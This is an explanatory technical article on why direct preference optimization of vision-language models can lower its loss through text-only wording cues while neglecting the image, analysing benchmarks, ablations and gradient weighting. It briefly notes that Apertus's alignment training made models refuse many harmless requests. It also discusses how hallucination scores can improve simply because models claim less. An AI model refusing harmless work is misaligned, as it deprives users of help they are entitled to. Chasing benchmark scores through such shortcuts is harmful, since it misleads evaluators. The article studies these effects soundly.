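# Preference optimization that ignores the image in vision-language models

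## What does it mean for preference training to ignore the image?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text as input and answers in text. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides its training into three phases: pre-training on images with captions, instruction tuning on questions with model answers, and alignment with human preference. The last phase usually relies on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same question about the same image, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Its main purpose for VLMs has been to reduce hallucinations, which are statements in an answer that the image does not support. Such training does not necessarily improve the model's use of images, even though hallucinations can only be identified by checking the answer against the image.

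*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt at preference training for VLMs, includes a photograph of a motorcycle parked at the roadside with nobody on it. The question is "What is the gender of the person riding the motorcycle in the image?" One model in the paper's comparison answered that the rider is a woman. The correct answer is that no one is riding the motorcycle. An ordinary preference pair would mark the correct answer as preferred and the other as rejected.

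A model could learn to favour the correct answer by checking the photograph for a rider. But if the preferred answer in the rest of the training data often disputes the question, the model can do equally well without using the photograph, by favouring any answer with a phrase like "no one" in it. Such a model would still rank the two answers the same way if the photograph were replaced with one of a woman riding the motorcycle, even though the correct ranking would be reversed.

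A text-only cue is a feature of the wording that predicts the preferred answer without the image. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes something similar. It divides the difference between two answers into real quality, random variation in phrasing, and a shallow bias that correlates with the preference label but is unrelated to human judgment. A model that fits the shallow bias gets the training pairs right without learning what people judge to be better.

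### How an image reaches the language model

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes the simple design of LLaVA, an open-source VLM used in many experiments on this problem. A vision encoder, a network already trained to extract features from images, converts the image into a series of vectors. A trained matrix then converts each one into a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. As *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains, the model joins these "visual tokens" to the tokens of the question and generates its answer from the combined sequence, one token at a time. According to *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), training has two stages. The first adjusts only the matrix, and the second also adjusts the language model.

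The model receives the image as extra vectors in its input, and it could produce a fluent answer without them. Its language prior is the answer it would give using only the question and its knowledge of text. There is reason to expect this prior to be strong. Sun and colleagues point out that LLaVA learned from about 150,000 synthetic dialogues about images, while some text-only models had over 100 million training examples.

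Language priors caused captioning errors before VLMs of this kind existed. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) compared the mistakes of captioning systems with the guesses of a language model that was given only the preceding words. One system captioned a picture as a plate of food with broccoli and a fork. The picture had no fork, but "fork" was the language model's top guess for the last word. Systems that hallucinated more tended to make more mistakes that matched the language model's guesses.

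### The DPO loss

Most work on VLMs trains on preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for text. For a VLM, each training example has an image *m*, a question *q*, a preferred answer *y<sub>w</sub>* and a rejected answer *y<sub>l</sub>*. The model being trained gives an answer *y* the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)$. A frozen reference model, normally a copy from before preference training, gives it $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,q)$.

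The derivation starts from a goal that earlier methods pursued with reinforcement learning. The model should give answers with a high reward $r(m,q,y)$ without drifting far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(m,q,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid m,q)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid m,q)\big]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the positive number β sets the price of drifting. For any given reward, the best model has an exact form:

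$$\pi^*(y\mid m,q)=\frac{1}{Z(m,q)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,q)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(m,q,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here $Z(m,q)$, the partition function, is a sum over every possible answer that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is far too expensive to compute. But one can turn the equation around and solve for the reward:

$$r(m,q,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,q)}+\beta\log Z(m,q)$$

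The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. It assumes that an evaluator prefers *y<sub>w</sub>* to *y<sub>l</sub>* with probability $\sigma(r(m,q,y_w)-r(m,q,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Both answers belong to the same image and the same question, so the term $\beta\log Z(m,q)$ occurs in both rewards and cancels. Putting the model in training in place of the ideal one, and making the observed preferences as probable as possible, gives the loss:

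$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid m,q)}\Big)$$

The two terms inside the brackets are the implicit rewards of the two answers, and their difference is the margin. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 10 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 10, the margin becomes 2 and the loss falls to about 0.13. The loss falls by the same amount whether those changes in probability come from the photograph or from the phrasing.

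The cancellation has a price. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions which differ only by a term depending on the prompt imply exactly the same preferences. For a VLM the prompt includes the image. A preference pair therefore carries information about which answer is better under this image, and none about which image better suits a given answer. (If the two sides of a comparison had different images, their partition functions would in general differ and would not cancel.)

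### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, named the problem "unconditional preference", after finding that DPO without any images gave a benchmark score similar to that of DPO with them. An unconditional preference is a learned preference between answers that stays the same whatever image the model receives. The phrase "ignoring the image" can, however, mean any of the following:

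- The training signal can be met without the image: some rule about wording ranks the pairs correctly.
- The trained model's answers do not change when the image changes.
- The trained model hallucinates.

None of these implies another. If every preferred answer in a dataset is the shorter one, a model can reduce the loss by learning to stop early. The training signal did not require the image, but the model's answers can still depend on the image as much as before. Conversely, if a VLM's vision encoder passes on nothing useful, its answers will not vary with the image, even after training on pairs that only the image can decide. Its loss will also stay near 0.69 unless it memorizes the pairs, because the text alone does not show which answer is preferred.

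Hallucination is also distinct from ignoring the image. Rohrbach and colleagues list both visual misclassification and language priors as likely causes. A model that mistakes a fox for a dog has used the image but misread it, and it may make this mistake even after training on pairs that required close attention to images. Conversely, a model that always answers "This is a picture" ignores the image completely and never hallucinates. A model that has learned from wording alone to mention fewer things will also probably hallucinate less than before.

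The claims also require different experiments. Training without the images, or trying to predict the preferred answers from their wording, tests whether text can satisfy the training signal. Changing the image and comparing the answers tests whether they depend on the image. Checking the answers against what is in the picture tests for hallucination.

In *PEA-DPO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a LLaVA model's internal representations of 200 samples, using the original images and copies without the key content, and found that the two sets largely overlapped. They call this "visual insensitivity". The finding is relevant to whether the model responds to the image, but overlapping representations do not establish that the answers were the same. The overlap also existed before DPO, so preference training cannot be its only cause.

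### What the benchmarks measure

Most of the numbers in this literature come from three hallucination benchmarks. They check whether answers are true of the image, but none of them changes the image to see whether the answer changes with it.

**MMHal-Bench**, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 questions about photographs, twelve of each of eight types. These types include counting, spatial relations and "adversarial" questions about something that is not in the picture, such as a motorcycle's rider. The developers picked questions on which an early LLaVA model hallucinated. A language model, originally GPT-4, grades each response from 0 to 6. According to *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026), a score below 3 counts as a hallucination, and researchers report the mean score and the percentage of responses that count as hallucinations.

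The grader judges responses using a list of the objects in the image and a human reference answer, without receiving the image. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts on two models' responses matched human judgment in 94% of cases. For *RLHF-V*, however, Yu and colleagues judged the text annotations too incomplete for GPT-4 to detect hallucinations reliably, and used human graders instead. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) disagreed with about 20% of the verdicts it checked by hand and found mistakes in both directions. Scores from different papers also may not be comparable, because the grader varies. *SHIELD* (2025) notes that OpenAI has deprecated the original version of GPT-4, and the *ReWEIGH* experiments use GPT-4.1 mini.

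The benchmark is also small. One question is worth about one percentage point, and a hallucination rate near one half has a standard error of about five points. Each question type has only twelve questions. In the *MDPO* experiments, Bunny, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, averaged 2.28 after standard DPO and 2.96 after a modified version that also compares images. About half of that gain came from the twelve adversarial questions, which all have a false premise and where the average rose from 1.50 to 4.17. A model that had learned to dispute questions worded that way would also gain there, and the score does not distinguish this habit from better vision.

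**Object HalBench** tests detailed descriptions of photographs from COCO, a large collection of labelled images. It uses the CHAIR scores of Rohrbach and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}\qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Lower is better for both ratios. Set-ups also differ here. Yu and colleagues used 300 images and eight prompts, had ChatGPT extract the objects from each description, and excluded from the second ratio any description that mentioned no COCO object. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) reports results on 500 images with one prompt and exact word matching.

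CHAIR covers only 80 kinds of object and disregards colours, numbers, positions and actions. But when annotators corrected hallucinations for *RLHF-V*, only 41.2% of the corrections concerned objects. A model could produce many more or many fewer of the other kinds of hallucination without any change in its CHAIR scores.

**AMBER** (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has 1,004 images annotated for 337 kinds of object. Preference studies mostly use the part that gives the model the prompt "Describe this image." Software picks out the nouns in the response and compares them with the annotations, without a language model as grader. This is cheap and repeatable, though it can, for example, count the "water" in "water bottle" as a hallucinated object. Besides a version of CHAIR, AMBER reports the share of responses with at least one hallucinated object (Hal), the share of mentioned objects that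 are on a list of likely hallucinations (Cog), and the share of objects in the image that the response mentions (Cover).

Coverage is included because a model can lower the other scores by claiming less. Suppose an image contains ten annotated objects, and a description names six of them plus two that are absent. Its CHAIR score is 25% and its coverage is 60%. If the description is cut off after three correct objects, CHAIR falls to zero and coverage to 30%, though the model's vision hasn't changed. The AMBER paper reports this experiment on real responses cut at different lengths, where hallucination and coverage tended to rise together as responses got longer. Sun and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in MMHal-Bench, where short or evasive answers can score well.

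Some of the published progress may come from models claiming less. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six methods that reduce hallucination by intervening while the model generates its answer, without retraining. On LLaVA-NeXT, hallucination tended to fall along with the share of real objects mentioned (correlations of 0.73 on CHAIR and 0.70 on AMBER), a pattern they call "risk suppression". But two of the six methods lowered CHAIR without losing real objects, and the study did not cover preference training.

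The *MDPO* results for preference training are mixed. With the modified objective, the share of Bunny's AMBER responses containing a hallucination fell from 64.9% to 37.7%, but coverage also fell, from 75.6% to 67.4%, so some of the improvement may come from reticence. On LLaVA-1.5, the share fell from 34.7% to 24.5% while coverage rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.4%, so naming fewer of the objects actually present cannot explain the drop. The usual Object HalBench scores don't include coverage, so a drop in CHAIR on that benchmark could occur with or without a loss of coverage.

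## Do the gains survive when images are removed from training?

If the wording of the answers is enough to satisfy the DPO loss, a VLM should learn about as much from preference pairs without their images as from the complete pairs. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2024 on Bunny-v1.0-3B, which joins the SigLIP vision encoder to Phi-2, a small language model. They took 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, a collection of 80,000 pairs with answers from twelve VLMs. They trained one copy of Bunny on the complete pairs and another on the same questions and answers without the images.

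Bunny scored 2.11 out of 6 on MMHal-Bench before preference training and 2.28 after standard DPO. DPO without images did "similarly, or even slightly better". Wang and colleagues concluded that DPO may prioritize language-only preferences and overlook the image. When they used more training pairs, Bunny's MMHal-Bench results did not improve with standard DPO, but they did improve with the modified objective that also compares images.

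The result is less striking than it sounds because standard DPO improved Bunny very little. It raised the score by 0.17 and lowered the hallucination rate from 58% to 56%, a difference of about two of the 96 questions. If scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 2, the average has a standard error of about 0.2, which is larger than the gain. So a model that scores about the same as Bunny after DPO also scores about the same as Bunny with no preference training. The experiment covered one small model, one benchmark and one automatic judge.

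Large changes on individual question types also partly cancel out in the average. After standard DPO, Bunny's score on questions about a scene's environment rose from 2.25 to 4.25, while its scores fell from 3.92 to 3.25 on attributes and from 2.17 to 1.42 on comparisons. Without the environment questions, the overall score would have dropped slightly. Each type has only twelve questions, so some of this is noise, but two models with equal averages could still have quite different abilities. The published breakdown by question type does not include the model trained without images.

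### Four explanations for the tie

Wang and colleagues attribute the result to DPO learning language-only preferences in both runs. The flat data curve fits this explanation, since a model may need only a few thousand pairs to learn a simple rule about wording, and further pairs would add little. But the curve could be flat for other reasons, such as answers that differ too much from Bunny's own. The run without images also shows only that a model can reach that score without them. The model trained with images may have used them and reached the same score.

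Another possibility is that MMHal-Bench is too insensitive to detect what the images contributed. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that randomly dropping 75% of the image tokens lowered two VLMs' accuracy by only about 3% on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. This is only indirect evidence, because the remaining tokens may still carry most of what a yes-or-no question needs, and MMHal-Bench uses open questions. The *MDPO* paper has a more relevant comparison. DPO on all 80,000 Silkie pairs barely changed the MMHal-Bench score of another model, Qwen-VL-Chat (from 2.89 to 3.01), but cut the share of its Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucinated object from 36.0% to 25.3%. MMHal-Bench can evidently miss a large change in hallucination. It does detect some improvements, though, since Bunny reached 2.96 with the modified objective.

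Training without images might also teach a model caution, such as claiming less or disputing questions, that carries over when it has a picture. Standard DPO with images showed little sign of this. On AMBER, it lowered Bunny's coverage only from 75.6% to 74.1% and raised LLaVA-1.5's from 51.8% to 55.1%. The run without images could have been different, but Wang and colleagues report only its MMHal-Bench result.

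Finally, the two runs may have learned different things despite their similar scores. One might have become better at counting and the other at rejecting false premises, and an average over 96 questions cannot rule this out. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models, which score answers instead of writing them, trained on different parts of the same data. The two had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations.

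### Varying the images in both training and testing

A crossed experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train three copies of one model on the same preference pairs, one with real images, one with blank images and one with no images, and then test each copy with and without images. The test would need to include pairs of pictures for which the same question has different correct answers, and to score descriptions for coverage as well as hallucination.

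If DPO teaches only language preferences, the training images should make no difference on any of these tests, and much of the learned behaviour should persist without a test image. If MMHal-Bench is too insensitive to detect a difference, the copy trained with real images should do better on the paired pictures despite the tie there. If the gains come from caution, coverage should fall and the model should dispute true premises as well as false ones. If the runs learn different things, they should get different questions right.

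In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with reinforcement learning instead of DPO. They used GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that earn a higher reward than the others. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with diagrams, running each condition three times. Before training, the model answered 17.5% of the test problems correctly with the diagram, 9.0% with a gray canvas in its place and 6.8% with no image. The table shows the percentage-point gains over these scores.

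| Supplied in training | Tested with the real image | Tested with a gray canvas | Tested with no image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real image | +23.8 | +1.9 | +3.6 |
| Text derived from the image | +17.1 | +2.4 | +3.7 |
| No image | +13.7 | +1.5 | +4.4 |
| Gray canvas | +12.5 | +1.4 | +3.2 |

More than half of the gain remained when the training data contained no visual information. In a 7B version of the model, training on gray canvases recovered 78% of the gain. The 3B models trained without visual information recovered about half of the gain even on the 497 questions where the original model already gave a readable answer, so better answer formatting does not explain the result.

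Yet these gains almost disappeared when the test image was missing. The models had been trained without images, but the training helped them mainly when they were tested with images. The same could be true of Bunny, so Wang and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence that the trained model ignores images.

Ye and colleagues also looked at which skills improved. The 3B models mostly improved at reading off a value at a marked location, by 14.3 points with real training images and 13.8 with gray canvases. Their ability to find a named point on a coordinate plot hardly changed with real images and got slightly worse with gray ones. At 7B, real images improved this skill by 3.5 points, while the 1.2-point gain from gray canvases was too small to distinguish from zero. This is some evidence that models with similar benchmark gains can differ in their visual skills, although the differences are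 small.

Removing the images from training eliminated nearly all of the gain when the researchers built a task that the model could not solve without the image. A typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point on a plot. Before training, the 7B model answered 0.3% of the training questions correctly without the image. Training with real images raised accuracy on new, denser plots from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. Training for 30 steps with gray canvases instead produced essentially none of the gain in any of four runs.

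Ye and colleagues also ran a test that kept the real images but added a caption answering the training question. This cut the gain by nearly two thirds. This setup is perhaps the closest parallel to a preference pair with a text-only cue, because the image is available but the model can be rewarded without using it.

DPO could behave differently from GRPO. When a question can't be answered without the image, nearly all the sampled answers are wrong, so GRPO has almost nothing to reinforce. DPO always has a preferred answer to favour, even when the image is replaced by a gray canvas that gives no reason to prefer it. A model could therefore learn patterns in the answers' wording or memorize pairs under DPO in cases where it would learn very little under GRPO.

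### Few direct replications

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Bunny experiment in 2025 or 2026 that runs DPO on ordinary preference pairs with a newer model. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) includes standard DPO on corrupted images, but only as a control for a different objective. In *Context Blindness in DPO*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) found that removing a helpful caption from the prompt barely changes the margin, but they kept the image.

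Most of the other evidence comes from different kinds of training. In *SeePhys Pro* (2026), a study of physics reasoning, reinforcement learning without images often produced much of the gain from normal training on two other benchmarks, MathVerse and MMK12, and sometimes matched or slightly exceeded it. The gains shrank as the experimenters deleted more of the training text, which suggests that they came from cues left in the text. Deleting only the numbers, only the formulas or only the answer options usually left some gain, so no single kind of text accounts for the effect.

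*SeePhys Pro* attributes these gains to regularities across the dataset that a model can learn without images, even though a single question may require its image. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in the image dataset RSRCC, where 97.6% of the 52,944 yes-or-no answers are "yes". A model could do very well on those questions by learning to answer "yes", even if each one is about a particular picture.

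In other settings, removing the images lowers performance. *MATRIX* (2026) found that post-training for materials science without images consistently lowered scores on image tasks, such as interpreting electron-microscope images and X-ray diffraction patterns, while reasoning about text held up fairly well. Permuting the answers so that they no longer matched the images brought several image-task scores close to zero. This is harsher than removing the images because it trains the model on false answers. Shuffling images among preference pairs would be milder than permuting answers, since each question would keep its own two answers and any text-only cue would remain.

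*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) added a stage of instruction tuning with the images withheld before the usual tuning with images. The extra stage raised scores on most vision tasks, especially those that depend on knowledge, but lowered them on reading text and charts. A model can apparently learn the form of the task before it sees any images. The experiment doesn't show that training can do without images, because the next stage used them.

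### Apertus 1.5 and text-only DPO

Some developers now use DPO on multimodal models without any image data. Xu and colleagues used only text in the DPO stages for Apertus 1.5, an open family of 8B and 70B models from a project led by the Swiss institutions ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS. The models accept images and audio, and earlier training stages included images.

For the 8B model, the developers sampled twelve answers to each of about 243,000 text prompts. A separate language model scored the answers for helpfulness, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a preference pair. The 70B model gave short and brittle responses with this procedure alone, so the developers first trained it on a fixed set of pairs with answers from a pool of 24 models.

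Preference training raised the average score on the text benchmarks used in development from 49.3% to 54.8% for the 8B model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the 70B model. Xu and colleagues report image scores for the released models, including 86.1% and 86.8% on POPE, but none from just before and just after DPO, so it is unclear whether text-only DPO improved or harmed the models' answers about images.

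The effects of preference training may spread beyond the training format. Scores also rose by 4.2 and 6.6 points when the models reasoned at length before answering, although they had not done so during preference training. The alignment stages also made the models refuse many more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Refusing such requests is different from leaving doubtful objects out of a description, but it makes caution a slightly more plausible explanation for Bunny's result.

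Comparing Apertus's image scores before and after DPO would show whether preferences learned from ordinary text carry over to images. It would not exactly repeat the Bunny experiment, because Bunny's pairs contained answers about images that had been removed, while the Apertus pairs never referred to images. The comparison would take little compute, because the developers have released the 8B model's checkpoints from before and after DPO.

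## How can the DPO loss fall without the model using the image?

For each preference pair, the DPO loss depends on a single number, the margin. The loss can fall without any help from the image because the margin has two sources. One can see them by splitting the implicit reward of an answer into a part that depends only on the question and the answer, and a part that also depends on the image:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,q)}=\underbrace{\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid q)}}_{\text{text part}}+\underbrace{\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid q)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid q)}\right]}_{\text{image part}}$$

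Here $\pi(y\mid q)$ is the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to question $q$ without the image. The text part measures how much training has changed this probability. The image part measures how much training has changed the image's effect on the answer's probability.

Subtracting the rejected answer's reward from the preferred answer's reward gives a text margin *T* and an image margin *V*. The loss is then

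$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(T+V)$$

The loss depends only on the sum, so raising *T* by 1 lowers it exactly as much as raising *V* by 1. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026), a study of VLMs that read pathology slides, likewise observes that when both answers concern the same slide, the question's prior can still separate them, "so the loss can fall without reading the tissue." However, a prior that the reference model already has does not lower the loss, because the implicit reward counts only changes from the reference model. To lower the loss this way, training has to strengthen that prior or add a new one.

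### The same loss from text or image

For the earlier photograph of a motorcycle with no rider, the preferred answer says that no one is riding it and the rejected answer says that the rider is a woman. With β set to 0.1, the value that Wang and colleagues used, a gap of 20 between the log-ratios of the two answers again gives a margin of 2 and lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.127.

If we replace the photograph with one of a woman riding the motorcycle, the rejected answer becomes the true one. For simplicity, we assume that the image margin keeps its size and changes sign. The table shows three models that reached the same loss on the original photograph.

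| What the model learned | Text margin | Image margin, original photo | Total margin, original photo | Loss, original photo | Total margin, photo with a rider |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Text cue only | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 2.0 |
| Image evidence only | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.127 | −2.0 |
| Mostly the text cue | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 1.0 |

The first model's reward is still higher for "no one", while the second model's is now higher for "a woman". The third model's margin depends on the image, since it falls by half, but it doesn't fall enough to reverse the ranking.

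If the training data also included the second photograph, with the preference label reversed, relying on the text cue would no longer lower the loss. A text margin of 2 would give a loss of 0.127 on one photograph and 2.127 on the other, an average of 1.127, which is worse than the loss before training. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) applies this idea to questions about spatial relations by balancing the preference pairs so that no spatial word or answer letter has a net advantage. The loss can then fall only if the model uses the relation shown in the image. An ordinary preference pair has just one image, so its loss doesn't penalize use of the text cue.

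The sizes of the two parts depend on the baseline. Ye and colleagues' models learned from training without images, but most of the gain appeared only when they had an image at test time. DPO might similarly teach a model to favour "no one" whenever it receives any image. Its question-only probabilities would barely change, so the formula above would assign the whole margin to the image part, even though the preference is the same for every image. A better baseline in such cases is the average reward over many different images, which leaves only what is specific to the given image in the image part. The loss is the same under either definition.

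### How a text cue weakens the signal from the image

A model might still learn from the image after it has learned a text cue, since a larger margin always lowers the loss further. But the incentive shrinks. Rafailov and colleagues derive the gradient of the loss, which determines how each pair changes the model. For a pair with margin *M*, it is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-M)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,q)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid m,q)\big]$$

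The factor $\sigma(-M)$ is the pair's weight. It is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.119 at a margin of 2, and 0.018 at a margin of 4. If a text cue produces a margin of 2, the pair then pushes the model to use the image with less than a quarter of the original weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model could degenerate without this weighting. But the weight depends only on the margin, regardless of whether the model reached it by using the image or a text cue.

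The remaining signal depends on how reliable the cue is. Suppose every pair contains a cue, the cue points to the preferred answer in a share *p* of pairs, and the model relies on it equally in all of them. The loss is lowest when the cue contributes a margin of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the average weight is then $2p(1-p)$. With a cue that is right 90% of the time, the margin settles at about 2.2 and the average weight at 0.18, a little over a third of its initial value. Half of that remaining weight comes from the 10% of pairs where the cue is wrong. The model could learn to use the image from these exceptions, but it could also memorize them. If the cue is always right, there are no exceptions, and the weight keeps falling towards zero. The argument therefore depends heavily on how accurate text-only predictors are on real preference data.

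*Gradient Starvation* (2020) studies the same effect in ordinary classifiers. In one example, a small network had to separate two groups of points in a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training did not help, and neither did switching to Adam, which rescales its steps and so might have compensated for small gradients. The paper also proves, for a linearized network with two classes and two coupled features, that strengthening one feature can reduce the network's final response to the other. The DPO loss has the same logistic form as the loss in the proof, so a similar effect is plausible, but the paper does not study DPO or VLMs.

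*DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from VLMs. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 90% of a dataset of about 180,000 preference pairs and tracked rewards on the rest, which they sorted into four groups by difficulty. Rewards for the harder groups stayed below those for the easier groups throughout training. This is consistent with a model that does well on easy pairs and learns less from hard ones. However, they measured difficulty by how clearly existing vision-language models separate the two answers. One measure uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, so a pair can count as easy because the image shows which answer is better. The result does not show that text cues make pairs easy or that learning the easy pairs held back learning from the hard ones.

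### Measuring the two parts during training

Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, come closest to measuring the split directly. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the RLHF-V preference data and tracked how much the log-probability of each answer rose above the reference model's, both with the image and with the question alone. For preferred answers, this gain was larger without the image than with it. They conclude that preference training can increase a model's reliance on language at the expense of the image.

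The result shows that DPO changes what the model would answer without an image, but not that the text part produced the margin, because the margin also depends on the rejected answer. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred answer rises by 5 with the image and by 6 without it, while the log-probability of the rejected answer falls by 15 with the image and rises by 4 without it. The preferred answer gains more without the image, as in Chen and Li's experiment. But the gap between the two answers grows by 20 with the image and only 2 without it, so the image accounts for 18 of the 20. Chen and Li plot the gains for both answers but do not report this difference.

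This version of DPO also includes a reward anchor, an extra loss term that pushes up the preferred answer's implicit reward. The anchor might contribute to the rise in that answer's text-only probability, so the curves may look different for standard DPO. In the same set-up, the gain with the image on preferred answers had a clearer advantage for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a newer model. The balance between the two parts seems to vary between models.

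Chen and Li also tracked LLaVA during instruction tuning and found nearly identical gains with and without the image, which they read as evidence that the improvement comes from text. But the gains would also match if the image boosted the correct answer by the same amount before and after tuning. Before instruction tuning, such models mostly produce short descriptive phrases, so learning to write full answers could account for much of the gain in both conditions.

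### The theory in PEA-DPO

Feng and colleagues use a similar split to explain the "visual insensitivity" that they report in *PEA-DPO*. They divide the policy's margin, which is the difference between the log-probabilities that the trained model gives to the two answers:

$$G(m)=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,q)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid m,q)=\Delta_t+\Delta_m(m)$$

The text term $\Delta_t$ is the same difference for the question alone. The image term $\Delta_m(m)$ is how much more the image raises the preferred answer than the rejected one.

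Researchers have described two kinds of failure. A model with across-image insensitivity prefers one answer over another by nearly the same amount when the image changes, for example from a person reading outdoors to a picnic. A model with within-image insensitivity fails to tell the important details of an image from the irrelevant ones, and might confuse a screwdriver with a toilet brush.

The first theorem compares an image that fits the preferred answer with one that fits it less well. By the theorem, if *G* is at most slightly larger for the better-fitting image, then so is $\Delta_m$. But $\Delta_t$ is the same for both images and cancels, so the difference in *G* equals the difference in $\Delta_m$, and the theorem only restates its assumption. The assumption also sets no lower limit on the difference, so it would hold even for a model whose preference for the right answer falls sharply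 when it receives the right image. Such a model is sensitive to the image, so the condition needs to limit the absolute difference.

The second theorem adds the assumption that the worse image changes the log-probability of each answer by at most a small amount ε. The image term for that image is then at most 2ε in size. If the image term also changes by at most δ between the two images, it can be no larger than δ + 2ε for the better image. This follows from the triangle inequality, provided δ limits the absolute difference. So if one image has little effect on the preference, and changing the image has little effect, then the other image has little effect too. The theorem does not show that DPO produces either condition, or which details within an image the model uses.

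When $\Delta_m$ is near zero, *G* is approximately equal to $\Delta_t$, which can be large, so a model can strongly favour the preferred answer based on wording alone. Feng and colleagues are therefore wrong to infer that *G* must also be near zero and that the model can't tell the preferred answer from the rejected one. They also present increasing *G* as a remedy for within-image insensitivity, but a larger *G* doesn't guarantee better use of the image.

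The policy's margin also differs from the reward margin that standard DPO trains, which is β times the change in *G* from the reference model. Suppose the reference model favours the true answer by 30 units of log-probability for both motorcycle photographs, and DPO then adds 20 units in favour of "no one" regardless of the photograph. The trained model favours "no one" by 50 when the motorcycle has no rider and "a woman" by 10 when a woman is riding it. The reward margin is 2 for both photographs, so DPO has taught the model an unconditional preference. The model still answers correctly each time because it still uses the image as it learned to do earlier.

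The experimental evidence in *PEA-DPO* is the overlap, mentioned earlier, between the model's representations of images with and without their key content. The paper plots this overlap but doesn't quantify it. The representations of 200 different photographs are already spread widely, so the two sets can overlap even if removing the key content shifts every representation. Measuring how far each one shifts, or training a classifier to tell the two versions apart, would be more sensitive.

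In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) trained such classifiers on the vision encoders of six VLMs, using images in which the part relevant to the question was either blurred or clear. On 83 samples where blurring hardly affected the output of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the classifiers identified the blurred images with 72–79% accuracy, while the VLMs' most likely next token changed on only 2–11% of the samples. An encoder's representations can therefore reflect a change that has little effect on the output, so testing representations cannot replace testing answers. However, the choice of samples made a low rate of token changes likely, and detecting blur is easier than extracting what the question asks about.

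### Why text cues might come first

The gradient argument also applies in reverse, since a model that first learned to use the image evidence would have little signal left for learning the text cue. The argument therefore explains neglect of the image only if the text cue is easier or faster to learn, and none of the evidence below measures the order in which DPO learns the two.

One conjecture is that the language model is much better prepared to use text than images. A phrase like "no one" is in the answer itself, and if it marks the preferred answer in thousands of pairs, each pair pushes the model in a similar direction. To use the image, the model has to find the relevant part of each photograph and compare it with the answer. *When Language Overrules* (2025) notes that most multimodal models combine a language model trained on trillions of text tokens with a vision encoder trained on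 much less data. Researchers have offered this asymmetry as an explanation for over-reliance on text, but it does not measure what happens during DPO.

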